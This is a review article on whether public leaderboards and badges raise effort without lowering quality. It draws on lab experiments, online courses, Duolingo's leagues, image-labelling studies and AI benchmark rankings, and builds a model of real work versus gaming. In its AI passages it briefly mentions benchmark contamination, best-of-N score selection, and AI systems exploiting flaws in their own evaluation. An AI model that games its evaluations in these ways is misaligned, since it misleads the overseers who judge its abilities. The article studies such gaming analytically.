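# Do Public Leaderboards Raise Effort Without Lowering Quality? Evidence from Online Learning, Fitness Apps and AI Benchmarks

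## How a ranking can raise effort and change where it goes

A leaderboard is a list, visible to others, that ranks participants by a score, such as a fitness app's list of friends ordered by the steps each has walked this week. A badge is a visible token that a participant receives for reaching a set goal, such as the cloth badge a Scout earns by passing a first-aid test. Any number of Scouts can earn it, and *Steering User Behavior With Badges* (Huttenlocher, 2013) contrasts badges in this respect with prizes that depend on rank. Gamification is the use of game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards outside games. *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (Deterding, Dixon and colleagues) links the term to the rapid spread of consumer software inspired by video games.

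In artificial intelligence the participants are mostly companies, and the score comes from a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text) on office-type knowledge work, coding, science and a general category (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Updating an index can reorder the list even if no model on it has changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered this index in fourth place in October 2026. It lost the place within days, when the firm updated the index (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*).

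Effort is the time, attempts or resources that a participant puts in. The ranked metric is the number the leaderboard uses to order participants, such as steps, quiz points or the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Quality is what that number stands in for, such as health, knowledge of a subject or a model's usefulness. Gaming is effort that raises the ranked metric without raising quality. For example, a walker who clips the step counter to a dog's collar raises the step count without getting healthier.

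### Why a visible rank changes effort

Some people like being ahead of others regardless of what it brings them. Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2015), in *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, isolated this motive in a laboratory. Groups of 17 people repeated a task over several rounds for a flat wage, so harder work earned no extra money. They were recruited at random from a large pool, so they had little reputation to protect. Output was about 20% higher in sessions where each person learned their own rank after every round than in sessions without ranks. Whether people saw their rank privately on a screen or heard it in front of the whole room made no statistically significant difference, so at least part of a leaderboard's effect on effort does not depend on an audience.

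A rank also gives people a goal. NeoAcademic's *Gamification Works a Lot Like Goal-Setting* (2015) describes a brainstorming experiment by Landers, Bauer and Callan in which four groups were given different instructions, from "do your best" to a nearly impossible target. A fifth group saw a leaderboard that showed the same targets as scores, but was not told to reach any of them. It did about as well as the groups with the difficult and nearly impossible goals. The result depended on whether participants thought the scores were worth pursuing. Those who did outperformed the group with the nearly impossible goal, while those who didn't performed worse than that group.

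People also learn from a ranking how they compare with others. A student who was content with 70% may study more after learning that most of the class has 85%, or may give up on the subject.

A ranking can also affect reputation and income when outsiders read it. In July 2026 an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, took first place in a coding chart run by the evaluation platform Arena. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story about Chinese competition, cited the placing. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. That correlation is only weak evidence that rank itself brings in customers, because a better model would tend to rank higher and sell better even if no buyer looked at a leaderboard.

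Rankings can discourage people too. Iwan Barankay, a management professor at Wharton, argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *Ranking Employees* that workers at the top see no reason to try harder, while those far behind lose heart and give up. Gill and colleagues' laboratory results point the other way for both groups. People who had just come first worked 21% harder than the average for everyone who received ranks, and people who had come last worked 13% harder. Those in the middle, in ninth or tenth place, fell more than 10% below that average, although they still did more than people who received no ranks. Last place may have been easier to bear in the laboratory because participants were among strangers for only an hour, rather than with colleagues they would see all year.

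In a field experiment in Zambia, ranking trainees lowered their exam scores. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014), in *Awards unbundled*, studied 314 trainees in a one-year course for community health workers. After each exam, some trainees received a private letter with their own results, and others received the same letter with their class rank added. The trainees with ranks scored 0.31 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures the spread of scores), and 0.38 lower where the letter also named the top four performers. Scores fell as soon as the school announced the scheme, before anyone had seen a rank, and the weaker trainees lost most. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that people who feared a low rank studied less so that they would learn less about their ability from it. When the scheme also offered the best and most improved trainees recognition, through a letter from the health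 ministry or a profile in a newsletter sent to their home community, average scores were about the same as in the group without ranks.

For settings other than flat-wage laboratory tasks, Gill and colleagues list sixteen papers in which feedback on relative performance raised output and five in which it lowered output. Counting papers is a crude way to weigh evidence, but it suggests that discouragement is real but less common. Gill and colleagues also list three papers in which such feedback harmed some other aspect of the work. In those cases, a rise in output alone would not show that the feedback had helped.

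### A model with two kinds of work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They argue that incentives motivate hard work and also direct attention among duties. For example, tying a teacher's pay to pupils' test scores may make the teacher work harder, but it may also draw time away from curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which a test of basic skills leaves out. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

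A small model in the same tradition can be applied to leaderboards. A participant chooses an amount g of work that raises quality and an amount m of work that raises only the metric, neither of them below zero, so as to make the following as large as possible:

v·g + w(a·g + b·m) − ½(g² + m² + 2c·g·m)

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is what a unit of g is worth to the participant without any ranking, through interest, pay or professional pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it.
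- a and b are the points that a unit of g and a unit of m add to the score. The whole score, a·g + b·m, is the ranked metric.
- w is the weight on rank, that is, how much the participant values each point for the sake of the place it brings. Without a ranking, w is 0.
- The last part is the cost of the work. The squares make each further unit more tiring or expensive than the one before. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the two kinds of work compete for the same time and attention. At c = 0 they do not compete at all, and near 1 they are almost interchangeable.

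The model does not separately represent measurement error or the worker's dislike of risk, both of which Holmstrom and Milgrom include, or the effect of other people's scores on a person's rank. Here w stands for all three.

The participant goes on adding to each kind of work until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. When both kinds are being done, this gives two equations, the first for g and the second for m:

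v + w·a = g + c·m

w·b = m + c·g

The second equation gives m = w·b − c·g. Putting that into the first and collecting the terms in g gives

g = [v + w(a − c·b)] / (1 − c²)

Since c is less than 1, the denominator is positive, so a higher weight on rank, w, raises g only if a is greater than c·b. This is because a higher w makes real work more rewarding by a and gaming more rewarding by b, but each unit of gaming reduces the net reward from the next unit of real work by c.

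In this example, v = 1, c = 0.5, and w rises from 0 to 1. Without a ranking, gaming takes effort and brings no reward, so the participant starts from g = 1 and m = 0 in both cases below.

| Case | w | Quality work g | Gaming m | Total effort g + m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 0.2, b = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| a = 0.2, b = 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 3.79 |

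With a = b = 1, both kinds of work earn the same points. Because the participant also values g for its own sake, gaming is not worthwhile at any weight up to 1, and the score rises because quality rises. With a = 0.2 and b = 2, a unit of gaming earns ten times as many points as a unit of real work. Quality work then falls by almost three quarters, while the score rises about nineteenfold.

Goodhart's law is the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the core of this idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the UK.

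In the model, the damage depends on the stakes. With a = 0.2 and b = 2, there is no gaming until w reaches about 0.26, and g rises slowly to about 1.05. Beyond that point, gaming displaces real work. By w = 0.31, g is back to its starting value, and it keeps falling as w increases. A leaderboard may therefore do some good when people care about it a little, but harm once careers or sales depend on it.

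The effect on g also depends on c. If the two kinds of work did not compete (c = 0), the same gameable ranking would raise g from 1 to 1.2, and the gaming would be extra, wasted effort. With c below 0.1, more weight on rank would still raise g. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered the opposite extreme, where effort moves freely between tasks and the employer cannot measure an essential one. The best contract in that case pays a fixed wage with no incentive, which for a leaderboard would correspond to taking it down. An organiser who wants to keep the leaderboard can try to lower b, for instance by hiding the test questions, or to raise a with a test that covers more of the real task.

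The discouraged trainees in Zambia fit the model if w can be negative. Someone who would rather not stand out in a ranking does less g and no m, so quality falls without any gaming. A ranking can therefore lower quality by reducing effort or by misdirecting it. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding the exam questions better would not have helped the Zambian trainees.

More recent models include rivals again. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which "creative" effort pays off more for people with expertise, while "mechanistic" effort, such as routine tuning of a program, raises anyone's score. Competition leads the less able contestants, but not the most able, to put too much effort into the mechanistic kind. In their model, concentrating the reward more sharply at the top increases creative effort, which is a reason to doubt that stronger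 rewards for rank always lower quality, as the second case above might suggest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 argument to AI systems that exploit flaws in their own evaluation, and Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat AI developers as the players.

### What a study has to measure

Total effort roughly doubles in both cases in the table, but the score improves far more in the case where quality collapses. A researcher who recorded only effort and scores would therefore favor the leaderboard that made quality worse. To find out whether a ranking raised effort without lowering quality, a study needs to measure effort, the ranked metric and quality separately, and establish what would have happened without the ranking.

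Effort is hard to observe directly. Gill and colleagues, as is common in such experiments, use the word for measured output in the task. This causes no problem when there is only one way to do well at the task. In other settings, hours, attempts or money spent are closer measures of effort.

To judge quality, a study needs a measure that participants could not work on directly. The exams in the Zambian course met this need because trainees had little to do but attend class and study, and the school used timed, supervised exams in four versions to prevent copying. A lower score there very probably meant less learning. In AI, the usual measure is performance on held-out test data, which are questions or records hidden from participants and used to check their results. Prediction contests, for example, show contestants a public score during the contest but choose the winner by a private score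 on other hidden data.

Hidden test data help reveal overfitting, where a model fits the particular test data so closely that its score doesn't hold on new data. They also help with contamination, where a model's training data include benchmark questions or answers, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer can also raise a published score through best-of-N selection, which means testing N versions and publishing only the highest score. Some of that score will be luck, and a new test of the chosen version would show how much.

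The hardest part of measuring a ranking's effect is usually estimating what would have happened without it. A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the leaderboard or badge. A natural experiment uses a change that the researchers did not make but that affected people at a known time, such as a site removing its leaderboard. Even a trial can fail to isolate the ranking's effect. In Zambia, each treatment went to one whole classroom of about 60 trainees, so something peculiar to one room could be mistaken for an effect of ranks, though the school rotated its teachers to reduce that risk.

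Unless chance partly determines rank, the people at the top of a list differ from those at the bottom in skill and habits as well, which makes the effect of rank hard to isolate. Gill and colleagues avoided this problem by breaking ties at random, so that people with equal output in a round received different ranks, and then comparing what they did next. Standard statistical methods that did not use the random tie-breaking gave markedly different answers on the same data.

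Research on badges ran into the same difficulty. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found that as users came closer to earning a badge, they did more of the activity that counted towards it. The badges seemed to change the mix of activities as well as the total. But users' activity changes over time for many reasons, and, as *Determining Impact of Social Media Badges* (2017) points out, no data exist on how the same users would have behaved without the badge. In *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) fitted a new model of user behaviour to data from thousands of Stack Overflow users and found that this steering was less widespread than researchers had thought.

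## Badges and leaderboards in online courses

Denny's *Do badges work?* describes a randomised trial of badges on PeerWise, a website where students write multiple-choice questions and answer their classmates' questions. More than 1,000 students in one class took part for four weeks in March 2012, and the full results came out in 2013. Every student had to write one question and answer twenty. A randomly chosen half of the class could see and earn badges, for example by returning on ten days in a row and answering a few questions correctly each time.

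Students who could earn badges submitted 22% more answers than the others and were ahead on all but one day of the trial. They also used the site on more days. The whole class submitted almost 100,000 answers, several times what the course required, so the badges added to work that many students were already doing by choice.

The badges had no effect on the number of questions that students wrote. Denny notes that most badges for answering set a goal, while most badges for writing depended on reputation. One writing badge, for instance, required at least five classmates to rate a student's question "excellent". Students can't be sure of earning such a badge by working longer, and writing a good question takes more time than answering one, which may explain why the badges didn't increase writing. At least the badges for answering didn't draw students away from writing, a risk identified in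 the theory of incentives for several tasks.

The share of correct answers did not fall as students answered more questions, which is good evidence against careless clicking. If students normally get 70% of questions right, and the badges led them to add 22% more answers by guessing at random among five options, they would get about 20% of the extra questions right. Their overall accuracy would then fall to 61%, a drop that would have been easy to see in a trial this large.

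Accuracy is much less useful for measuring learning, because students on PeerWise choose which questions to answer. A student can keep up a high accuracy on easy questions without learning anything, while one who learns a lot may show no rise in accuracy after moving on to harder questions. Comparing learning would require both halves of the class to sit the same test on questions they had not practised. Denny and four co-authors looked at exam results in a later experiment, *Empirical Support for a Causal Relationship Between Gamification and Learning Outcomes* (2018), and reported that badges led to more self-testing, which in turn improved scores.

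Four weeks is also a short time. In a 2012 survey at the University of Auckland, one student said the badges had led them to work more and learn more effectively, but two others said the effect had worn off after the beginning. Another ignored the badges because they didn't count towards the grade.

Kyewski and Krämer tested badges over a whole semester and found little evidence that they made a difference, according to the news site eLearningInside. The quiz badge, in gold, silver or bronze, went to the students who had answered the highest share of questions correctly. A student who won gold with full marks in the first week could drop to silver in the second if classmates did better. Because this badge depended on other students' results, it was partly a ranking, unlike most of the badges on PeerWise.

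### Leaderboards for teachers and in open courses

In *Exploring the Effects of Leaderboards on an Online Professional Development Course*, Lazaro and De Leon (2024) randomly assigned 91 teachers at a private school to one of two versions of a five-week, self-paced online training course. One version had a leaderboard showing the names and ranks of the top ten participants. The school's course software logged the teachers' activity, and everyone took a 30-question test before and after the course.

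The group with the leaderboard visited the course pages 9.6% more and spent 23.8% more time on them, so an average visit was about 13% longer. It also completed 137.5% more of the optional activities. The paper gives only the percentage for these activities, and 19 completed activities against 8 would be enough to produce it.

Lazaro and De Leon take the extra optional work as a sign that the leaderboard did not damage the teachers' own interest in the course. This doesn't follow if the optional activities earned points, because teachers who cared only about their rank would also have done more of them.

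The leaderboard group also scored higher on the final test (p = 0.05, at the usual threshold for statistical significance). The table gives the scores and two measures of gain. In this kind of study, a gain is normally the share of the possible improvement that someone achieved. For example, a teacher who goes from 15 to 24 out of 30 has made 9 of the 15 points still available, a gain of 0.6. The last row shows approximate pre-test scores, calculated from the group gains with this formula.

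| | With leaderboard | Without leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average final test score, out of 30 | 24.26 | 21.44 |
| Gain calculated from the group's average scores | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Average of the individual gains | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Implied average score before the course | about 16.3 | about 14.1 |

If Lazaro and De Leon used this formula, the leaderboard group was about 2.2 points ahead before the course began and 2.8 points ahead at the end. The initial difference was not statistically significant, but in groups of about 45 people a two-point gap can arise by chance and still distort the final comparison. The leaderboard group improved by roughly 7.9 points and the other group by 7.3. The gains still favour the leaderboard, because the group that started higher had less room to improve. The trial therefore gives fair evidence that effort rose, weak evidence that learning did, and no sign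 that the extra effort reduced learning.

It's also unclear how much of the effect came from ranking. The leaderboard listed only ten names, so most participants had no visible rank at any given time. Lazaro and De Leon recommend comparing points alone with points plus a leaderboard, since the points themselves may have encouraged people.

Private and public rankings can have different effects. Massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join over the internet, attract large numbers of people, but many soon stop taking part. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Social Comparison on MOOC Participation*, Li and Zhang (2016) worked with one of the largest MOOC platforms in China to test ways of keeping students active. They randomly assigned students to small payments, a private comparison with other students, a public comparison, or a control group.

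The payments did not significantly raise participation. Students who received the private comparison participated significantly less than those in every other condition, including the control group. All the differences that Li and Zhang report involve the private comparison, so their result is stronger evidence against private rankings than for public ones.

In Gill and colleagues' laboratory, by contrast, people worked about equally hard whether they learned their rank in private or in front of others. The results may differ because the laboratory participants had to stay for the session, while a MOOC student who finds out privately that others are ahead can stop studying without anyone noticing. The Zambian trainees, whose exam scores fell when they received their class rank by private letter, had to stay on the course but, like the MOOC students, could study less. Li and Zhang measured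 participation rather than learning, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the students who stopped participating would have learned much by continuing.

Feedback can also help some students and hinder others, which an average would not show. Leung, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Could Gamification Designs Enhance Online Learning through Personalization?*, followed 760 college students on a MOOC platform for five weeks and gave them different kinds of gamified feedback on their performance. Positively worded feedback that made no comparison with other people increased both engagement and learning among students who strongly wanted to avoid doing badly, but it had a negative effect among students who mainly wanted to master the subject.

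This feedback did not rank anyone, so it is only indirect evidence about leaderboards, but it offers one reason why trials disagree. If a course has equal numbers of both kinds of student, an average effect near zero could mean that half gained and half lost. The same design would then produce a different average with a different mix of students.

### Lower motivation in a gamified class

Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the effects of gamification in the classroom*, studied 71 students in two courses with the same curriculum over a 16-week semester. One course added a leaderboard and badges. The students answered surveys four times. Over time, those in the gamified course reported less motivation, less satisfaction and less control over their learning than those in the other course.

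According to extracts from the paper's results on the annotation site Hypothesis, motivation was similar in the two courses at first. By the second survey it had risen in the ordinary course and fallen in the gamified one, and the gap remained at the third. Effort rose in both courses throughout, with no significant difference between them. The leaderboard and badges therefore neither raised nor lowered effort here, whereas a leaderboard in remedial high-school courses reduced it.

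Hanus and Fox conclude that gamification lowered exam scores by lowering motivation. They estimated how much of the difference in exam scores between the courses was due to motivation. Students in the gamified course were 0.30 points lower on a seven-point motivation scale, and each point on that scale was associated with 4.59 more points on the final exam. Multiplying these gives a loss of about 1.4 exam points.

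The rest is the difference between the courses for students with equal motivation, which was 2.15 points in favour of the gamified course. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.20 points against it to 7.50 points in its favour, so the true difference may well be zero. In the standard version of this analysis, the two parts add up to the total difference, which here is a lead of about 0.8 points for the gamified course. That is small compared with the uncertainty. The data show that less motivated students did worse in the exam and that the gamified course had more of them, but not that its students did worse overall.

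Even that link may not be causal, because students who know the subject well may both enjoy it more and score higher. Like the Zambian study, this one is also weakened by having only one class of each kind.

The drop in motivation still matters because it fits a well-known theory about rewards. A reward can strengthen people's interest if they see it as information about their competence, the theory holds, but weaken it if they see it as a means of control. For example, a student who used to read out of curiosity may start reading for badges and stop when there are none left to earn.

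Hanus and Fox also cite a 2013 study in which Domínguez and colleagues examined an online learning platform with trophies, competition and leaderboards. Students who used the gamified version scored higher overall, but they did worse on writing assignments and participated less in class.

### How easy lessons can earn a high rank

In the studies discussed so far, students had little opportunity to raise their scores without doing the work the teacher wanted. Learners on the language app Duolingo had plenty of opportunity to raise theirs without doing the intended work. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues, 2022) describes how the app's leagues worked at the time and how some learners exploited them.

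Each week, Duolingo placed users at random in groups of 30 and ranked the members of each group by the experience points they earned that week. The users at the top moved up a league, and those at the bottom could drop down one. There were ten leagues, from Bronze to Diamond. Members of a group could be studying different languages at different levels, so the leaderboard compared only their points.

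Here is how a learner could rise without learning, using invented numbers for the points and times:

1. A new lesson earns 15 points and takes ten minutes, because the learner has to work out unfamiliar words and grammar.
2. An old lesson that the learner knows by heart also earns 15 points, but takes two minutes.
3. Anna studies new lessons for an hour a day. She completes six a day and earns 630 points in the week.
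4. Ben repeats the old lesson for 20 minutes a day. He completes it ten times a day and earns 1,050 points in the week.
5. Ben finishes above Anna with a third of her study time and no new knowledge.
6. If Anna wants to overtake him, the quickest way is to repeat old lessons too.

An hour of Anna's kind of work earns 90 points and an hour of Ben's earns 450. These are the values of a and b in the model of real work and gaming. The degree to which the two kinds of work compete, c, is close to 1 because an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other. In the model, more weight on rank raises real work only if a is greater than c·b. Here c·b is close to 450, far above 90, so more weight on rank would not raise real work.

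The real complaints in Hadi Mogavi and colleagues' material follow the same pattern. One user called repeating stories one of the easiest ways to collect points. Another objected that the app kept awarding the same points for repeating the first skill in timed practice. A third had dropped out of the Diamond league after earning 800 points in a week, although meeting Duolingo's "extreme" goal of 50 points a day would have earned only 350.

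Hadi Mogavi and colleagues collected 357 posts and more than 30,000 comments from Duolingo's forums, written between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 15 users from around the world. Users most often gave competitiveness as their reason for misusing the points. One wrote about climbing the leagues, "I didn't even care about what I was learning." An interviewee who had spent many nights collecting points came to see real learning as an obstacle. Another, who was learning Chinese, cheated to climb the leaderboard and then got most answers wrong when not cheating.

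Misuse also spread between users. One interviewee joined a group in which everyone else had ten times as many points, assumed they were all cheating, and cheated too to avoid losing a place in the Diamond league. Some users put in a great deal of effort. One described practising for six or seven hours, until 3 a.m., and getting repetitive strain in the wrist and shoulder.

These accounts show that learners gamed the app and how they did it, but not how common this was. The researchers searched the forums for words such as "cheat", "misuse" and "harmful", and interviewed only people who had misused the app's game elements. Even so, complaints about misuse made up only about 21% of the forum material. The researchers did not test what these learners knew or compare them with a group that had no leagues. Some of them might have given up the language sooner without leagues to keep them interested.

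Users suggested several remedies. In the model, awarding fewer points each time someone repeats an old lesson would lower b, and awarding more for advanced lessons would raise a. Letting people switch off the leagues would remove the weight on rank for anyone who did not want it. The first remedy has a drawback, because some repetition is useful. Language learners forget words that they don't review, and the app sent users who had made too many mistakes back to old lessons. Ideally, the points for a repeated lesson would depend on how much the learner had forgotten, but that is harder to measure than whether they had finished the lesson.

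### Combined results from many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Meta-analyses of gamified learning usually express the effect in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine results from tests with different scales. An effect of 0.5 means that the average student in a gamified class scored higher than about 69% of students in an ordinary class.

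Meta-analyses of gamified learning find moderate positive effects. *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three from 2020 and 2021, with effects of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.56. Zeng, Sun and colleagues later combined 22 experimental studies from 2008 to 2023 and also found a moderate positive effect on academic performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Gamified Clinical Skill* (2026) reports an effect of 0.55 on nursing students' knowledge for web and mobile tools with elements such as quizzes, badges and leaderboards. This estimate comes from six studies with only 295 students in total, and its confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.87.

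Combined figures for participation, such as visits or time spent, are harder to find. Researchers more often combine questionnaire answers about motivation. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* covers 31 studies of school pupils and reports an effect of 0.654 on motivation. However, motivation can differ when effort does not, as it did between Hanus and Fox's two courses.

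The results of the school studies also varied a great deal, and about 89% of that variation reflected real differences in the effect rather than chance. This percentage and the width of the published confidence interval can be used to estimate roughly how much the true effect varies between settings. If the studies were similar in size and their effects followed a bell curve, the true effect would be below zero in about one setting in six. A teacher who adds game elements can therefore expect a benefit, though the effect may be negative.

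These averages don't measure the effect of leaderboards alone. A typical gamified class also has points, badges and instant feedback on quizzes, and the feedback could help students learn even if nobody ranked them. Clearing House Unterricht's *Von Wettkämpfen zu Rollenspielen* (2025), a German guide for teachers, presents a meta-analysis in which Dai and colleagues compare combinations of game elements to find which improve learning most. Such comparisons can help a teacher choose a combination, but measuring the leaderboard's own contribution requires a trial that changes only the leaderboard.

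Bai and colleagues come closer to the question of rank because they sort gamified classes by what students had to do to earn a reward. They reviewed 16 studies of classes that offered tangible rewards, such as small gifts or extra course grades. Academic performance tended to be better where students earned the reward by outperforming others and the stakes were low, meaning that it did not affect course grades. This fits the model's prediction that a ranking can help when people care about it a little but harm when they care about it a lot. However, the evidence is thin because only two of the 16 studies compared gamified classes with and without the rewards. The other 14 compared a whole gamified package with an ordinary class, so other features could explain the difference.

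Study quality is a wider problem. Bai and colleagues read 691 papers in full and excluded 193 because they had no comparison group. Without one, a class's improvement over a semester is little evidence about gamification, since students usually know more at the end of a course than at the beginning. Meta-analyses can exclude such papers, but they cannot correct for every flaw in the rest. For example, if an enthusiastic teacher runs the gamified class and a colleague runs the ordinary one, the comparison partly measures the difference between the teachers.

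Short trials may also overstate the benefit, because a new game element attracts attention that later fades. The PeerWise trial lasted four weeks and the teacher-training trial five, and both found more effort. The two semester-long studies, by Kyewski and Krämer and by Hanus and Fox, had less favourable results. They also differed from the shorter trials in other ways, so testing whether novelty explains the difference would require a long randomised trial that records effort every week and ends with a common exam.

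## Points, levels and leaderboards in image labelling

Image labelling means attaching words to pictures, for example to make them searchable or to train computers. It suits research on leaderboards because researchers can count the labels and judge their quality separately. In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* (2017), Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues asked 273 people to describe the mood of 15 abstract paintings and varied only the game element on the screen.

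The participants came from the university's list of volunteers and worked online for about 22 minutes. They saw each painting for five seconds and then typed as many descriptive words, or tags, as they liked. Chance decided which of four versions each person used:

- The plain version had no game elements.
- The points version gave 100 points for every tag, whatever its quality.
- The leaderboard version added a list of four other players with 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The researchers had invented these players, but participants did not know that.
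- The levels version replaced the players with a progress bar, and participants reached a new level at each of the same four scores.

To measure quality, Mekler and colleagues removed nonsensical tags and articles such as "the". Two people then rated how well each remaining tag fitted the emotional content of the painting, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (well), and their ratings agreed closely. Participants rated their intrinsic motivation, meaning how interesting and enjoyable they found the task, on a seven-point scale. The averages below combine the published figures for two personality types.

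| Version | People | Tags per person | Tag quality (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

Points raised the number of tags by about 19% and the leaderboard by about 39%. The differences in quality (p = 0.54) and motivation (p = 0.70) were not statistically significant. Levels worked about as well as the leaderboard, so most of the leaderboard's advantage over plain points probably came from giving people targets rather than rivals.

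If all 21 or so extra tags in the leaderboard group had received the lowest rating, average quality would have fallen from 1.44 in the plain version to about 1.32. The actual average was 1.42, with a rough margin of error reaching down to about 1.35. That rules out the worst case, but the extra tags could still have been moderately worse. Quality also had little room to fall. If the raters used whole numbers, an average of 1.44 means that more than half of the plain version's ratings were already the lowest possible.

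In all four versions, people who typed more tags tended to type worse ones. Mekler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have sacrificed quality for quantity, but note that the data can't establish this. Someone who accepts only tags that fit well will type fewer of them, with or without a leaderboard.

### Why only quantity rose

People felt no more competent with game elements than without them. Mekler and colleagues had expected them to feel more competent, and so to enjoy the task more and do more of it. The researchers conclude that the elements worked as outside incentives, which earlier research had linked more strongly to the quantity of work than to its quality.

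A simpler explanation is that participants saw only how many tags they had typed, never whether any of them suited the painting, so the score gave them no help or reason to choose better words. Mekler and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the mood of an abstract painting has no obvious right answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a leaderboard rewards quantity alone, and doesn't rule out that other leaderboards could improve quality.

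The result on motivation may also depend on what participants knew about the purpose of the work. In *Disassembling Gamification* (Mekler, Tuch and colleagues, 2013), 172 people tagged abstract paintings with or without points, and half learned that their tags would advance science. Points alone or a stated purpose alone raised intrinsic motivation, but combining them raised it no further. In the 2017 experiment, everyone heard that their tags would help computers sort images by emotion, so points may have had little further effect on motivation.

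Points increased the number of tags but not the share that made sense. Telling people why good tags mattered to the science did not change the number of tags, but it raised the sensible share slightly, from about 93% to 94%, without any change in the score.

### Two measures of quality

The commentary *Gamification Absolved?* reports a different result from the same research programme. It says that game elements significantly improved tag quality in *Do points, levels and leaderboards harm intrinsic motivation?* (Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with 295 people and the same four versions of the task. The full paper, reprinted in *The Motivational Potential of Digital Games and Gamification* (Mekler, 2015), uses "quality" in a much narrower sense.

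The 2013 paper checked the tags against a German dictionary of over 1.3 million entries. Nonsensical tags made up 8.2% of the total in the plain version, 7.4% with points, 6.2% with the leaderboard and 4.9% with levels. A participant who typed the German word for "table" under every painting would have passed this check, but the raters in the 2017 experiment would have given the tag a low rating. The two results are compatible because game elements can lower the share of gibberish without making the real words fit the paintings better.

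The leaderboard lowered the percentage of nonsensical tags mainly because people typed more real words alongside about the same amount of nonsense. Multiplying the percentage by the average number of tags gives roughly four or five nonsensical tags per person in every version. This is still mild evidence against gaming, since people did not type much more nonsense even though it earned as many points as a well-chosen word.

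In the 2013 data, the total time spent did not differ significantly between versions, so people using the versions with game elements typed more tags in about the same time. In the leaderboard group, 23% typed more than 100 tags, as did 21% of the levels group, compared with about 3% in the plain version. First place required 100 tags, which again suggests that people were working towards the targets.

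Some of the same people may have taken part in both experiments, so it is safer not to count the second as a full replication. Mekler's thesis presents them as two studies, but the participants' average ages were almost the same, 32.85 and 32.80, and the average number of tags in each version differed by less than two between the experiments.

### Paid workers

In *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives*, Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues compared an ordinary image-labelling job for online crowd workers with Wordsmith, a game with points, levels, badges and an hourly leaderboard of the top five players. In the first experiment, workers in both groups earned 2 cents for labelling one image with two keywords. The 423 people who played Wordsmith labelled 32 images each on average, while the 600 in the ordinary job labelled one.

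Workers on the ordinary job could not label a second image, so Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the amount of work is meaningless. The limit also affects the cost comparison, because Wordsmith produced about 34 times as many keywords for less money, but the ordinary workers could not contribute extra keywords for free.

In *Qrowdsmith*, Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues paid 800 workers to count objects such as cars and bicycles in street photographs, with 100 in each of eight conditions. Workers had to complete either one photograph for £0.20 or eleven for £0.50, and could then continue without pay. Two conditions had no game elements. The other six had a scoreboard, badges and levels, and gave workers one point for each completed photograph, regardless of how accurate their counts were.

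With or without game elements, at least 96 of the 100 workers in each condition completed more photographs than required. When eleven photographs were compulsory, workers without game elements completed 1,023 extra photographs in total and those with them completed 1,132, about 11% more. When only one was compulsory, the totals were 1,682 without game elements and 1,849 with them, a difference of about 10%. The typical worker did not do more with game elements, and Maddalena and colleagues suggest that a few very keen players account for the difference.

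Even that gain may be due to chance. Workers in four other groups used the same game and received an offer only when they tried to leave. Until then, their experience matched that of the 100 workers who labelled 1,132 extra photographs, yet their totals ranged from 948 to 1,270. The average across all five groups was 1,075, only 5% above the group without game elements.

The offers promised a reward for labelling eleven more photographs. The table shows the six conditions in which the first eleven photographs were compulsory. The last column gives workers' pay per photograph, excluding the recruitment platform's fee.

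| Condition | All photographs | Photographs after accepting an offer | Offers completed | Pay per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 2,123 | none | none | 2.4p |
| Game elements only | 2,232 | none | none | 2.2p |
| Game and £0.50 offer | 2,800 | 689 | 35% | 2.4p |
| Game and 11-point offer | 2,417 | 303 | 18% | 2.1p |
| Game and special badge offer | 2,347 | 299 | 17% | 2.1p |
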